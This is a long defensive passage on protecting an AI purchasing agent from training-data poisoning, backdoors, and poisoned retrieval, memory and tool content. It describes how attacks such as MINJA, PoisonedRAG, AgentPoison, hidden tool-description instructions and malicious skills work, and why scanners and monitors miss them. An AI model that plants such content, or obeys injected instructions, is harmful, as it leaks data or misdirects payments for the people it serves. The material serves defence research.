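Sources differ on whether the method protects against triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that it does, provided that a trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open challenge. The proof applies to an input that contains a trigger, but the vote on that input may be much closer than the votes on ordinary test cases. A developer can calculate the lead for each input as it arrives and send those with close votes to a person. This works only if the attacker has planted no more bad records than the lead can withstand.

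### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits each record's influence within a single training run. At each update, the training software adds random noise, so that changing a few records makes only a small difference to the probability of any result. Researchers developed the technique to protect personal data, but the same property limits poisoning. Let *M* be the noisy training method, and let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that differ by at most *r* records. For any set of outcomes *S*,

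P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

where ε and δ are small if the noise is large relative to *r*.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this to protect agents that learn from recorded trajectories without trying actions themselves. If rewards range from 0 to *b*, the average reward *J* after poisoning satisfies

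*J*<sub>poisoned</sub> ≥ e<sup>−ε</sup>(*J*<sub>clean</sub> − *b*δ)

When δ is negligible, an ε of ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees at least half of the original reward.

For the Atari game Freeway, Liu and colleagues could guarantee half the reward with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, or about 70 of 976. They compare this with 0.008% for COPA, an earlier method that adapts partition-and-vote. But 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory, so the two percentages probably don't refer to the same dataset. COPA also certifies particular shortened games instead of average reward.

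The comparison of individual actions is fairer, because it matched the two methods on reward. In Freeway, the average action withstood 58.7 bad trajectories with the new method and 10.1 with COPA. In another game, Breakout, the figures were 7.6 and 6.6. COPA used 50 partitions, so it could not withstand more than 25 bad trajectories.

The noise makes the agent worse at its task. At the highest setting, the average reward fell from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385.4 to 268.4 in Breakout. With a different learning algorithm, the Breakout reward fell from 389.3 to 102.7. These were small networks playing video games, and the effect on a language-model agent's performance could be quite different.

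A guarantee about reward also does little to prevent leaks. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones while leaking customers' details, so such an attack could occur without violating the guarantee. To guard against leaks, the manufacturer would need the guarantee about individual actions.

### Caps and weights by source

Most developers won't train hundreds of models or accept a large loss of performance. They can still limit each source's contribution, though this doesn't provide a certificate. A cap sets the maximum number of records from one source. A weight reduces how often the model trains on a source's records, or how much each record changes the model.

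If a cap limits each source to *c* records and the attacker controls *m* sources, the training data contains at most *mc* bad records. The cap prevents a backdoor only if *mc* stays below the number of bad records the backdoor needs. That number varies between models and attacks, so the manufacturer can't calculate a safe cap in advance.

The effect of lowering an example's weight in training is harder to predict, because the model still sees every bad example. Like dilution with clean data, a lower weight should weaken a hidden preference but may do less against a triggered backdoor.

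Caps and weights both depend on identifying the source of the data correctly. An attacker can register many domains or post on other people's sites, so a cap should apply jointly to all sources the developer can establish have the same owner. A strict cap also discards good data when one honest supplier provides most of what is available.

The manufacturer could combine source limits with voting by keeping each source's records together. For example, it could train one model on its own buyers' demonstrations, one on the vendor's and one on the teacher's recordings, and have all three vote on each payment. If all three agree, one malicious source cannot change the result, however many bad records it supplied, because the other two models would outvote the one trained on its data. This guarantee fails if the sources share data or if all three models start from the same backdoored base.

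### Searching a finished model for triggers

A company that downloads a finished model can't change how its developer trained it, so it has to look for planted behaviour in the model itself. Ordinary tests reveal a backdoor only if they contain the trigger. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may be a particular tool description or something that builds up over several turns, so testing a model in a chat window doesn't show how it will behave inside an agent. The backdoor in *SilentCall* activates when the system date falls in a certain year, so tests run with an earlier date would miss it.

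In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could recover the trigger. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

Gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts a string of tokens to make the unwanted behaviour more likely, never recovered the planted trigger. It found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get past the model's safety training. Testing candidate triggers one by one worked much better. Hughes and colleagues added each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate, which identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

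However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. The experiment shows that a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion responses. The method is most useful when a defender can guess what the trigger might be. The manufacturer could test the names of its components, suppliers and file directories, since a backdoor aimed at its business would probably use one of these as its trigger.

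Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak. A buyer could treat this as a warning sign even without finding a trigger, although a model can be easy to jailbreak for other reasons.

Some scanners try to extract the trigger from what the model has memorised. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for memorised poisoned training data. Matsuoka reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, that result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 20%.

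The scanner depends on the poison appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor about the Harry Potter books and found only one related text among 512. At that rate, a defender would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one related text, and would then have to notice it. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with another model's made the related text stand out. The text would not have activated the backdoor, but it could have helped an investigator identify the backdoor's subject.

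The attacker's training method may also keep the trigger out of the generated text. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a trigger-reconstruction scanner on a publicly released backdoored model, and the scanner ranked the true trigger first. It recovered nothing from two other models whose backdoors worked every time. Those models were trained to predict only the responses in their training examples, not the prompts, so they may never have learned to reproduce the trigger. Developers often fine-tune models this way for ordinary reasons, so an attacker might avoid the scanner unintentionally.

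The same scanner flagged none of 18 models that had planted behaviour but no explicit trigger. The text it extracted from all 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed a problem that the automatic score missed.

Defenders can also search for the attacker's intended output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that gives the model a clean prompt followed by one possible first token of a response, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned a fixed malicious response, the correct first token may be enough to make it produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT could suit Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which always issued the same command, but it seems less suitable for a leak whose text changes with each customer's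 details.

### Examining activations and weights

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to detect something about the input or the model's likely response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke their activations down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly.

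A company searching for an unknown backdoor could not compare prompts with and without the trigger, as the researchers did, because it would not know the trigger. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could also miss one that contains the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that when a trigger makes a model answer a harmful request, the model's internal representation of that request becomes similar to that of a harmless one.

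Some methods examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a statistic calculated from the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. Part of the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. In eight further models trained to hide the trigger from this method, it no longer ranked first overall, but it still did at some individual places in the weights.

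Watch the Weights, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, combines weights and activations. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and reduces the difference to a few main directions of change:

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub>

It then runs the model on clean data and records how strongly the activations normally align with these directions. During later tasks, it flags any input whose alignment falls outside the normal range. The idea is that a trigger will activate a change from fine-tuning that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

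Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights on their backdoored agents. It flagged 100% of the attacks, but also 97% of the benign customer-service tasks and 100% of the benign web tasks. Because it flagged nearly everything, its perfect detection rate provides almost no evidence that it can recognise a backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to calibration. In customer service, they set the normal range with 1,000 samples of clean fine-tuning data. At least 93% of that data consisted of general tool-calling examples and the rest came from the airline tasks used to test the agent, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. For web browsing, the method flagged every benign task even though they calibrated it on 10,000 recordings from the same benchmark environment, with the same websites.

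A different threshold might have given better results, but the published rates don't show how well the underlying scores separated attacks from benign tasks. The manufacturer could calibrate the method on its own past orders, which would match its work much more closely. But if the trigger is the name of a component it orders every month, those orders would contain the trigger, and the method would treat the backdoor's activity as normal. The comparison also needs a base model from before the poisoning. If the manufacturer subtracts a base that already has the backdoor, the difference mostly reflects its own clean fine-tuning.

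### Monitoring what the agent does

A detector without access to the weights can also look for signs of a backdoor in an agent's trajectories. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) examines whether a detector trained on one model's trajectories works on another's. Sanna collected 1,198 trajectories, half of them benign, from agents running on six commercial and open models. The detectors used 51 measurements, including the time each step took, the order of tool calls and the amount of data the agent read.

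| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on one model, tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| Trained on one model, tested on the other five | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the six single-model detectors | 62.8% |
| Trained on all six models | 89.8% |
| Trained on all six models and told which one it is examining | 90.6% |

Half of the trajectories were benign, so 49.2% is no better than guessing. Sanna attributes the failure mainly to timing, which varied a lot between models. Some of that variation may come from the providers' hardware and networks, in which case a detector could stop working when a provider changes its servers. Giving the detector the model's identity added less than a percentage point, although Sanna emphasises its benefit. Most of the improvement came from training on all six models, and the results don't show how well such a detector would work on a seventh.

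Even the higher figures may be too optimistic for trained-in backdoors. Sanna simulated the attacks by adding malicious examples to the agent's instructions or by altering its tools, without changing any weights. Each malicious trajectory also had to differ noticeably from benign ones on at least two of the measurements, which excluded the attacks that would have been hardest to detect.

At realistic attack rates, false alarms would be a problem too. Sanna considers 10,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. The detector would miss about seven of those and flag about 703 benign sessions, so only 12% of its flags would be correct.

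General guardrails also did little when Boisvert and colleagues tested two of them on agents trained in poisoned environments. In customer service, the attack still succeeded every time. In web browsing, it succeeded 84.6% of the time with one guardrail and 92.7% with the other, compared with 91.7% without either.

### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data is the easiest repair to try. It can weaken planted opinions but is much less reliable against backdoors activated by a trigger. In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment, even increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples did not remove the backdoor.

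Unlearning is meant to remove a particular behaviour without retraining the whole model. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to respond correctly when the trigger is present, but the model may learn to ignore only the exact text in those examples. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the planted trigger, and the trigger itself in other positions, also produced harmful responses from backdoored models. This could help a defender search for a backdoor, because more than one input can activate it, but it makes removal harder to confirm.

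A developer can also disable the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, disabling certain features suppressed a backdoor that made the model change language. These were different from the features that best detected the trigger, which did not necessarily control the change of language. Disabling those might have left the backdoor working. A developer can therefore block a known backdoor in a controlled setting, though the model may still recognise the trigger.

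A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to work from the unwanted behaviour. Matsuoka's review covers targeted latent adversarial training, which pushes the model's activations towards the bad behaviour during training and teaches the model to respond well anyway. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. A developer using either approach would still need to check the result on its own model.

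Retraining from an earlier checkpoint gives the strongest guarantee that planted behaviour is gone, if the checkpoint was saved before the model trained on any poisoned data and the new training data contains none. The developer needs lineage records to establish both.

How much work this saves depends on when the poison entered. If it came from one vendor's demonstrations, the developer can return to the model as it was before fine-tuning. The manufacturer could do this with modest effort, because it has only 4,000 recordings. Poison in pretraining is harder to undo, because developers shuffle the corpus. If 250 bad documents are spread at random through a training run, the first will appear on average after 1/251, or about 0.4%, of the data. The bad documents would already have had some influence on almost every saved checkpoint, so the developer would have to start again.

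Partition-and-vote makes removal much easier. If the developer finds 100 bad records, it has to retrain at most 100 of the 500 small models. Some developers may value this exact removal more than the certificate.

### Testing whether removal worked

If the trigger is known, the obvious test is to measure the attack success rate again. The rate should match that of a control model trained the same way without the poison, because even a clean model may occasionally do something that looks like the attack. The tests should include reworded triggers and different positions in the prompt, and should run inside the complete agent with its usual tools and instructions. The task success rate should also not drop, since a model that refuses to do anything would pass every test for leaks.

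The number of tests matters because a weakened backdoor may work only rarely. If *n* independent tests produce no attacks, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3 / *n*

After 1,000 clean results, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the trigger is the name of a common bearing and the agent handles 5,000 orders for it each year, there could be up to 15 leaks a year.

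A backdoor may also be dormant rather than removed. One check is to fine-tune separate copies of the repaired model and the clean control on a few poisoned examples. If the repaired model picks up the old behaviour from far fewer examples than the control does, it probably kept part of the backdoor, and later training could bring the behaviour back.

When nobody knows the trigger, passing these tests is weak evidence that the planted behaviour is gone. The manufacturer would then have more reason to trust a model retrained from a checkpoint it can show was clean than one put through an unlearning procedure. If it suspects the base model, it has no such checkpoint of its own and would have to get a replacement from the supplier or switch to another model.

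## Protecting retrieved documents, memory and tool data

The purchasing agent reads new supplier documents every day, some only minutes before it acts on them. A false claim or hidden instruction in one of them can mislead the agent even if its training data was clean. The pump manufacturer therefore needs controls that work while the agent is running, to limit what enters the document store and the agent's memory and what that material can make the agent do.

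### How a planted document is retrieved and believed

An agent can't read a large document store in full for every order, so search software picks out the few passages that most closely match the agent's question and gives them to the model. To find them, the software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

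A planted passage has to rank among the few passages retrieved and then lead the model to give a false answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues designed an early attack, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), in which one part of each planted passage resembled the expected question so that it would be retrieved, and the other part supported the false answer. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in stores of up to millions of texts.

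A large store gives little protection because the model receives only the top results. If the purchasing agent retrieves five passages about a discontinued bearing and a supplier has planted all five, the model receives none of the hundred correct documents ranked below them.

*AgentPoison* (2024) applied the idea to agents that look up examples of past tasks before choosing an action. The researchers planted a few bad examples and optimised a trigger so that a request containing it would retrieve them. In one case, the planted action was for a driving agent to stop suddenly. The attack assumes a powerful attacker, who can write to the store of examples and also get the trigger into someone's request. Truong-Le and colleagues rate two defences tested against it, a filter for unusual text and automatic rephrasing of the request, as giving only limited protection.

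### How a false memory returns weeks later

An agent's memory is also a searchable store, but the agent writes much of it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four ways an entry gets there, according to a summary of the paper by Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools. A user may ask the agent to remember something, or a standing policy may require it to save certain kinds of fact. Software may also compress a long session into a summary, or the agent may turn past experience into a procedure for later use.

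Suppose a catalogue received in March falsely claims that the manufacturer has approved a certain supplier for urgent orders. The agent summarises the catalogue and saves the claim without recording its source. When an urgent order arrives in April, the search software retrieves the note. The agent now treats the claim as part of its own records, and the catalogue may no longer be available to check.

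An attacker can also plant false experience in an agent's memory. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the agent reads a document that causes it to store invented records of successful tasks. When it later looks for examples of a similar task, it may retrieve and copy those records.

Attackers usually find it easier to get malicious content into an agent's memory than to change the agent's behaviour. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested an attack on agents whose memories already held a simulated working week. On average, the attack got its content into memory 98% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour 60% of the time. Only two memory systems ever kept the attack out. Both rewrite content before saving it, which sometimes removed the malicious part.

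Agents can also retrieve a planted memory when working on a subject the attacker didn't target. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved planted memories for 94% to 98% of related questions and for 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. An agent could therefore retrieve a false note about a bearing supplier while ordering something else.

### Whether the attacks work in a memory already in use

The best-known memory attack, MINJA, requires no special access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) assumes that all users of an agent share one memory. The attacker asks, for example, an ordinary question about a patient but adds a claim that the patient's data has moved to another patient's record. The agent stores the question together with its own mistaken reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time, until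 the memory contains an ordinary-looking question followed by reasoning that leads to the wrong patient.

The researchers tested this on medical, shopping and question-answering agents. On average, the intended bad reasoning appeared in response to 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

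In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that these results depended on favourable conditions. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records already in it. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
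|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records, with more attack questions | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate records, with more attack questions | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six records had such a large effect because two of them were correct answers about the same patient. The search software ranked records by how few characters differed from the new question, so a record that named only this patient usually ranked above a poisoned one that named two patients. When the agent retrieved more records, the results again included poisoned ones.

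Dong and colleagues had also included legitimate records, usually from 30 or 50 ordinary questions, but none concerned the victim. When they increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other and from 98.9% to 97.8% in shopping. This suggests that the relevance of the legitimate records matters more than their number. Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in hospital systems with millions of records, but a large memory may not protect a patient who has no earlier record in it. Their experiment also used only one pair of patients. The manufacturer's most exposed supplier is probably a new one, because the agent has no correct memories about it yet.

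Keeping a separate memory for each user would block the simplest form of MINJA, though an attacker could still take over a user's account. It would not stop a supplier from poisoning that memory through documents the agent reads for the user.

Timing makes these attacks hard to test for. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. In the colleague's account, republished by Stuff, attacks that shifted the agent's behaviour gradually or waited for a trigger could look normal until late in the sequence. Some sequences looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next. A tester who stops after the agent has read a bad document and behaved well may therefore miss the attack. The attacks were all simulated, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать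 атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), so the study doesn't show how common such attacks are.

### Tool descriptions and skills

A model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, so an instruction hidden in one description can affect the agent even if it never uses that tool. For instance, the description of a currency converter could contain an instruction to include the customer's account number in every message. Many agents get tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, and a supplier can change a description after the manufacturer has approved it. Truong-Le and colleagues found 33 attacks in which content inserted in a tool's description takes effect when the agent selects or uses a tool. In one case, a general safety filter gave only limited protection.

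A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills are harder to protect than documents because the agent is supposed to follow them, so a rule against obeying instructions found in data would not apply. Scanners can also miss a malicious skill if its behaviour is spread over several files or comes from a remote service after installation.

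Estimates of the share of published skills that are malicious vary widely. In early 2026, the software security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent, and reported that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered 98,380 skills from two community registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the second study covered many more skills and counted only those whose malicious behaviour the researchers had verified.

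In both studies, a few attackers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 to one campaign, and in the other study a single actor published more than half of the 157. The percentage of malicious skills in a registry can therefore change quickly when one campaign starts or a moderator removes it. Neither study's percentage measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because a few popular skills may account for most installations.

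The manufacturer could keep its own list of approved tools and skills, store a hash of each description and file, and block any tool or skill whose hash changes until someone reviews it. It would also have to stop approved skills from fetching new instructions while running, since the stored hashes wouldn't cover those.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Attackers have already put instructions for agents on public web pages. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found ten examples, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One gave full instructions for making a $5,000 payment, and another tried to make coding agents delete files. Others were much milder, such as a request to credit a particular person with the page's content. The article doesn't report that any agent obeyed.

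Most evidence about memory attacks on commercial products comes from researchers' own demonstrations. *Hidden in Memory* reports that 24 of 25 attacks that had already worked in its experiments also planted the intended memory in the live ChatGPT and Claude interfaces. This shows that the attacks carry over to real products, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed. In a separate test, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, injected instructions that altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries and persisted into later sessions. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes Princeton research in which false memories in an agent that handles money persisted across sessions and users.

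*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a practitioner's view that attackers do not yet use the technique widely. That may be right, but a victim might see only a wrong payment and never trace it to a note the agent saved weeks earlier. For now, malicious skills are the better-documented threat.

### Rules for writing to memory

The simplest protection is to store each memory with a record of where it came from. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes Forcepoint's proposals, which include recording each item's source and whether anyone has confirmed it, flagging contradictions, and taking extra care with bank details. The table uses invented values to show what the manufacturer might store with one memory.

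| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Supplier K gives a 5% discount on orders over 500 bearings |
| Source | Page 12 of a catalogue received on 4 May, with a saved copy |
| Writer | The agent, while summarising documents for order 2216 |
| Status | Unconfirmed |
| Contradictions | The signed contract says 3% |
| Permitted use | Estimating prices, but not approving suppliers or making payments |
| History | First version, nothing replaced |

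Ordinary software should fill in the source, writer and status of each claim. If the model filled them in, an instruction in a malicious document could lead it to mark a claim as confirmed.

A new item then goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it for other tasks. Software compares it with existing memories and with records that outsiders can't edit, such as signed contracts. According to IT Pro, the system can reject a risky item, quarantine it, hold it until someone confirms it, or store it marked as untrusted. A note about a supplier's opening hours could go straight into memory as untrusted, but new bank account details should wait until a person confirms them.

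The system also needs a way to undo mistakes. If the manufacturer discovers that the May catalogue was malicious, it should be able to remove every memory that came from it, including summaries the agent later wrote using those memories, and then check the orders that relied on them. Those orders are quick to find if each action's log lists the memories the agent retrieved. Working out which memory caused a bad order is slower. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that one method, leaving out each retrieved memory in turn, requires replaying the whole task for every memory.

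Automatic trust scores are a poor substitute for these rules. Sunil and colleagues scored each candidate memory using several checks, including a model's assessment of its safety and relevance. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. The design even included a comparison with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital system would not have.

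The system also reduced each memory's score over time, on the theory that old information is less reliable. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can plant the memory shortly before the victim's request. The reduction might even help the attacker, because it lowers the scores of older, legitimate records that contradict the planted one.

Prompts that ask a model to look for attacks can miss attacks they weren't written for or wrongly flag ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues wrote one prompt specifically for the false claims in their medical tests. It caught 261 of 270 attacks in those tests but none of the 225 in shopping and question answering. A general prompt caught 244 of the medical attacks and 82 of the others, but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 ordinary questions on one of the two hospital datasets.

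*SMSR* (2026) tests signed memories against false company policies added either by changing the database directly or through a legitimate user's conversation with the agent. Only the policies added through conversation receive a valid tag.

Checks on single memories can also miss harmful combinations. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) describes records that each look harmless when the agent saves them but cause harm when it retrieves them together. For example, an attacker might plant one note that Supplier K handles urgent orders and another that urgent orders don't need a second quote. *MemShield* therefore checks memories when the agent retrieves them. It looks for signs of coordination, such as several entries from the same writer within a short time, though a patient attacker could spread the entries out.

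The most promising check is to look up important facts somewhere the attacker can't write. In the Stanford student project *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting memories the agent would retrieve. But the agent could also consult an authoritative tool, and it often answered correctly despite seeing the false memory. The manufacturer can check bank details against its supplier register, but it has no such source for many other facts, such as how well a new supplier's bearings perform.

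### Answering from each document separately

A planted document is most dangerous when it can influence how the model reads everything else. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, without seeing the others, and software combines the answers. An instruction hidden in one passage can then corrupt only the answer based on that passage.

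For a short answer such as a list price, software can take a vote across the passages, as it does with separately trained models. Each planted passage can cut the winner's lead by two, because it may push out an honest passage as well as add a false vote. Suppose ten passages give eight votes for €4.20, one for €3.90 and one for no answer. The lead is seven, so up to three planted passages can't change the result. Five could reverse it, with six votes for €3.90 and three for €4.20.

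*PoisonedRAG* planted five passages for each question, so the certificate could fail against an attacker who writes more. Limiting each supplier to one passage would help a lot, because the attacker would then need several supplier identities.

Longer answers are harder to combine because two correct replies may use different words. One of Xiang and colleagues' methods collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a reply from them. This may drop an important detail that appears in only a few answers.

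With ten passages, the method needs at least ten model calls instead of one. The calls can run at the same time, so the delay may be small, but they use more computing power. The agent also can't answer questions that require combining information from different passages, such as a total cost when one document gives the price and another the delivery charge. The manufacturer could use the vote for single facts that several independent sources report, and rely on other controls for everything else.

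### Labels that stay with the data

Voting protects an answer, while information-flow control protects actions. It means labelling data by trust or secrecy and enforcing rules on what labelled data may influence. Software attaches a label when data enters the system, and any result computed from several pieces of data takes the label of the least trusted one. If *c* is computed from *a* and *b*, then

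trust(*c*) = the lower of trust(*a*) and trust(*b*)

readers(*c*) = people in both readers(*a*) and readers(*b*)

The second rule protects secrets. If Supplier K may see only one quote and Supplier L only another, neither may see a comparison of the two. Before the agent sends a message, software checks that the recipient is on the message's list of permitted readers. Before a payment, it checks that the account number is trusted.

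These checks don't depend on recognising an attack, so better wording doesn't help the attacker. But language models make labelling difficult, because any part of a model's input might affect any part of its output. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, a cautious system has to treat everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted, which would stop most purchasing work.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. The second reads untrusted documents and extracts values such as dates and prices, but it can't use tools. A separate piece of software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules before every tool call. A malicious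 email can still change an extracted value but can't add a step to the program.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, messaging, travel and banking tasks while reading content that may contain hidden instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL guarantees that the agent's actions follow a set of written rules, so the protection depends on how good those rules are.

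*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system. Its main model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, as in an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software can store the text in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have a second, isolated model answer a limited question about it, such as whether an invoice mentions a delivery charge. If the main model must read the text itself, its trust label drops and the rules restrict what it can do next. In tests on AgentDojo, hiding information this way let the agent complete more kinds of task securely.

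Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have a model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the screens it might encounter. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a computer-use benchmark. CaMeL lost much less performance on AgentDojo, although the tasks there are different. The paper also describes a remaining attack, in which a malicious page changes what is on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

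### New bank details for a supplier

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay an invoice from Supplier K. An email that appears to come from the supplier says the supplier's bank account has changed. With labels in place, the agent would handle the payment as follows.

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a program that finds the invoice, gets the amount and account number, and calls the payment tool.
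2. The second model reads the invoice and the email and extracts the new account number. The software labels the number as untrusted and records the email as its source.
3. The program passes the number to the payment tool, and the label stays attached.
4. The tool's rule requires an account number from the supplier register. The number came from an email and doesn't match the register, so the tool refuses to pay.
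5. An employee phones the supplier on a number the manufacturer already had. If the change is genuine, the employee updates the register and a colleague approves the update.
6. The agent runs the payment again, using the account number in the register.

The agent doesn't have to judge whether the email is genuine, which is useful because a good forgery would fool many people too. The phone number for the call must not come from the email, because the attacker could then answer it. In the last step, the payment uses the account number in the register, so nobody has to relabel the email as trusted.

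The label also has to stay with the information in memory. If the agent saved the new account number as an ordinary note, it could retrieve the number a month later without its label and mistake it for the manufacturer's own information. The memory's source and status fields should therefore determine its label whenever the agent retrieves it.

The amount needs a different rule because it has to come from the invoice, which the supplier wrote. Requiring it to come from a trusted source would block every payment. The tool could instead compare the invoice with the original order and allow a small difference for delivery.

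### What labels miss

Labels can't detect false information from a trusted source. If an attacker breaks into the supplier register, or deceives the employee who updates it, the payment tool will accept the wrong account. Labels concentrate the risk in a few trusted records, which the manufacturer has to protect especially well.

They also can't fix a backdoor in the model that writes the program. Suppose the trigger is the name of a common bearing, and the employee's own request contains it. The model could then write an attacker's account number into the program. If the system treats everything this model writes as trusted, it will label the number as trusted. The payment tool should therefore check every account against the register, whatever its label.

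Untrusted data can influence a choice without passing a value to a tool. For example, a fake review might lead the agent to buy from Supplier K instead of Supplier L. The supplier's name and account come from the register, so every value in the order is trusted. CaMeL has a strict mode that also applies the untrusted label to steps that depend on untrusted data. This covers such cases but blocks more legitimate work, since nearly every purchase depends on something a supplier wrote.

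Blocking too many actions can make the system less safe if employees get used to overriding it. The manufacturer could instead set rules for each input to a tool. For example, the rules could let an untrusted catalogue determine which bearing the agent chooses, within a spending limit, but not the delivery address or the account. A misleading catalogue could still sometimes cause a poor purchase, but the manufacturer would accept this because the limit keeps the loss small.

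Labels on actions also don't prevent the agent from misinforming people. If the second model summarises a malicious contract wrongly, an employee may make a bad decision based on the summary. The label can show that the summary relies on the supplier's document, but the employee still has to read the contract before signing it.

### Limiting permissions and confirming risky actions

Some attacks will get past every check on data, so the last protection is to limit what the agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the permissions its task requires. An agent that compares catalogues doesn't need access to the payment tool. The one that places orders could have a daily spending limit and permission to send data only to suppliers in the register. The limit should apply to the total of all orders, because an attacker could get around a limit on each order by splitting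 a large order into smaller ones.

The payment service should enforce these limits itself. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions fails if a hidden instruction or a backdoor makes the model ignore it.

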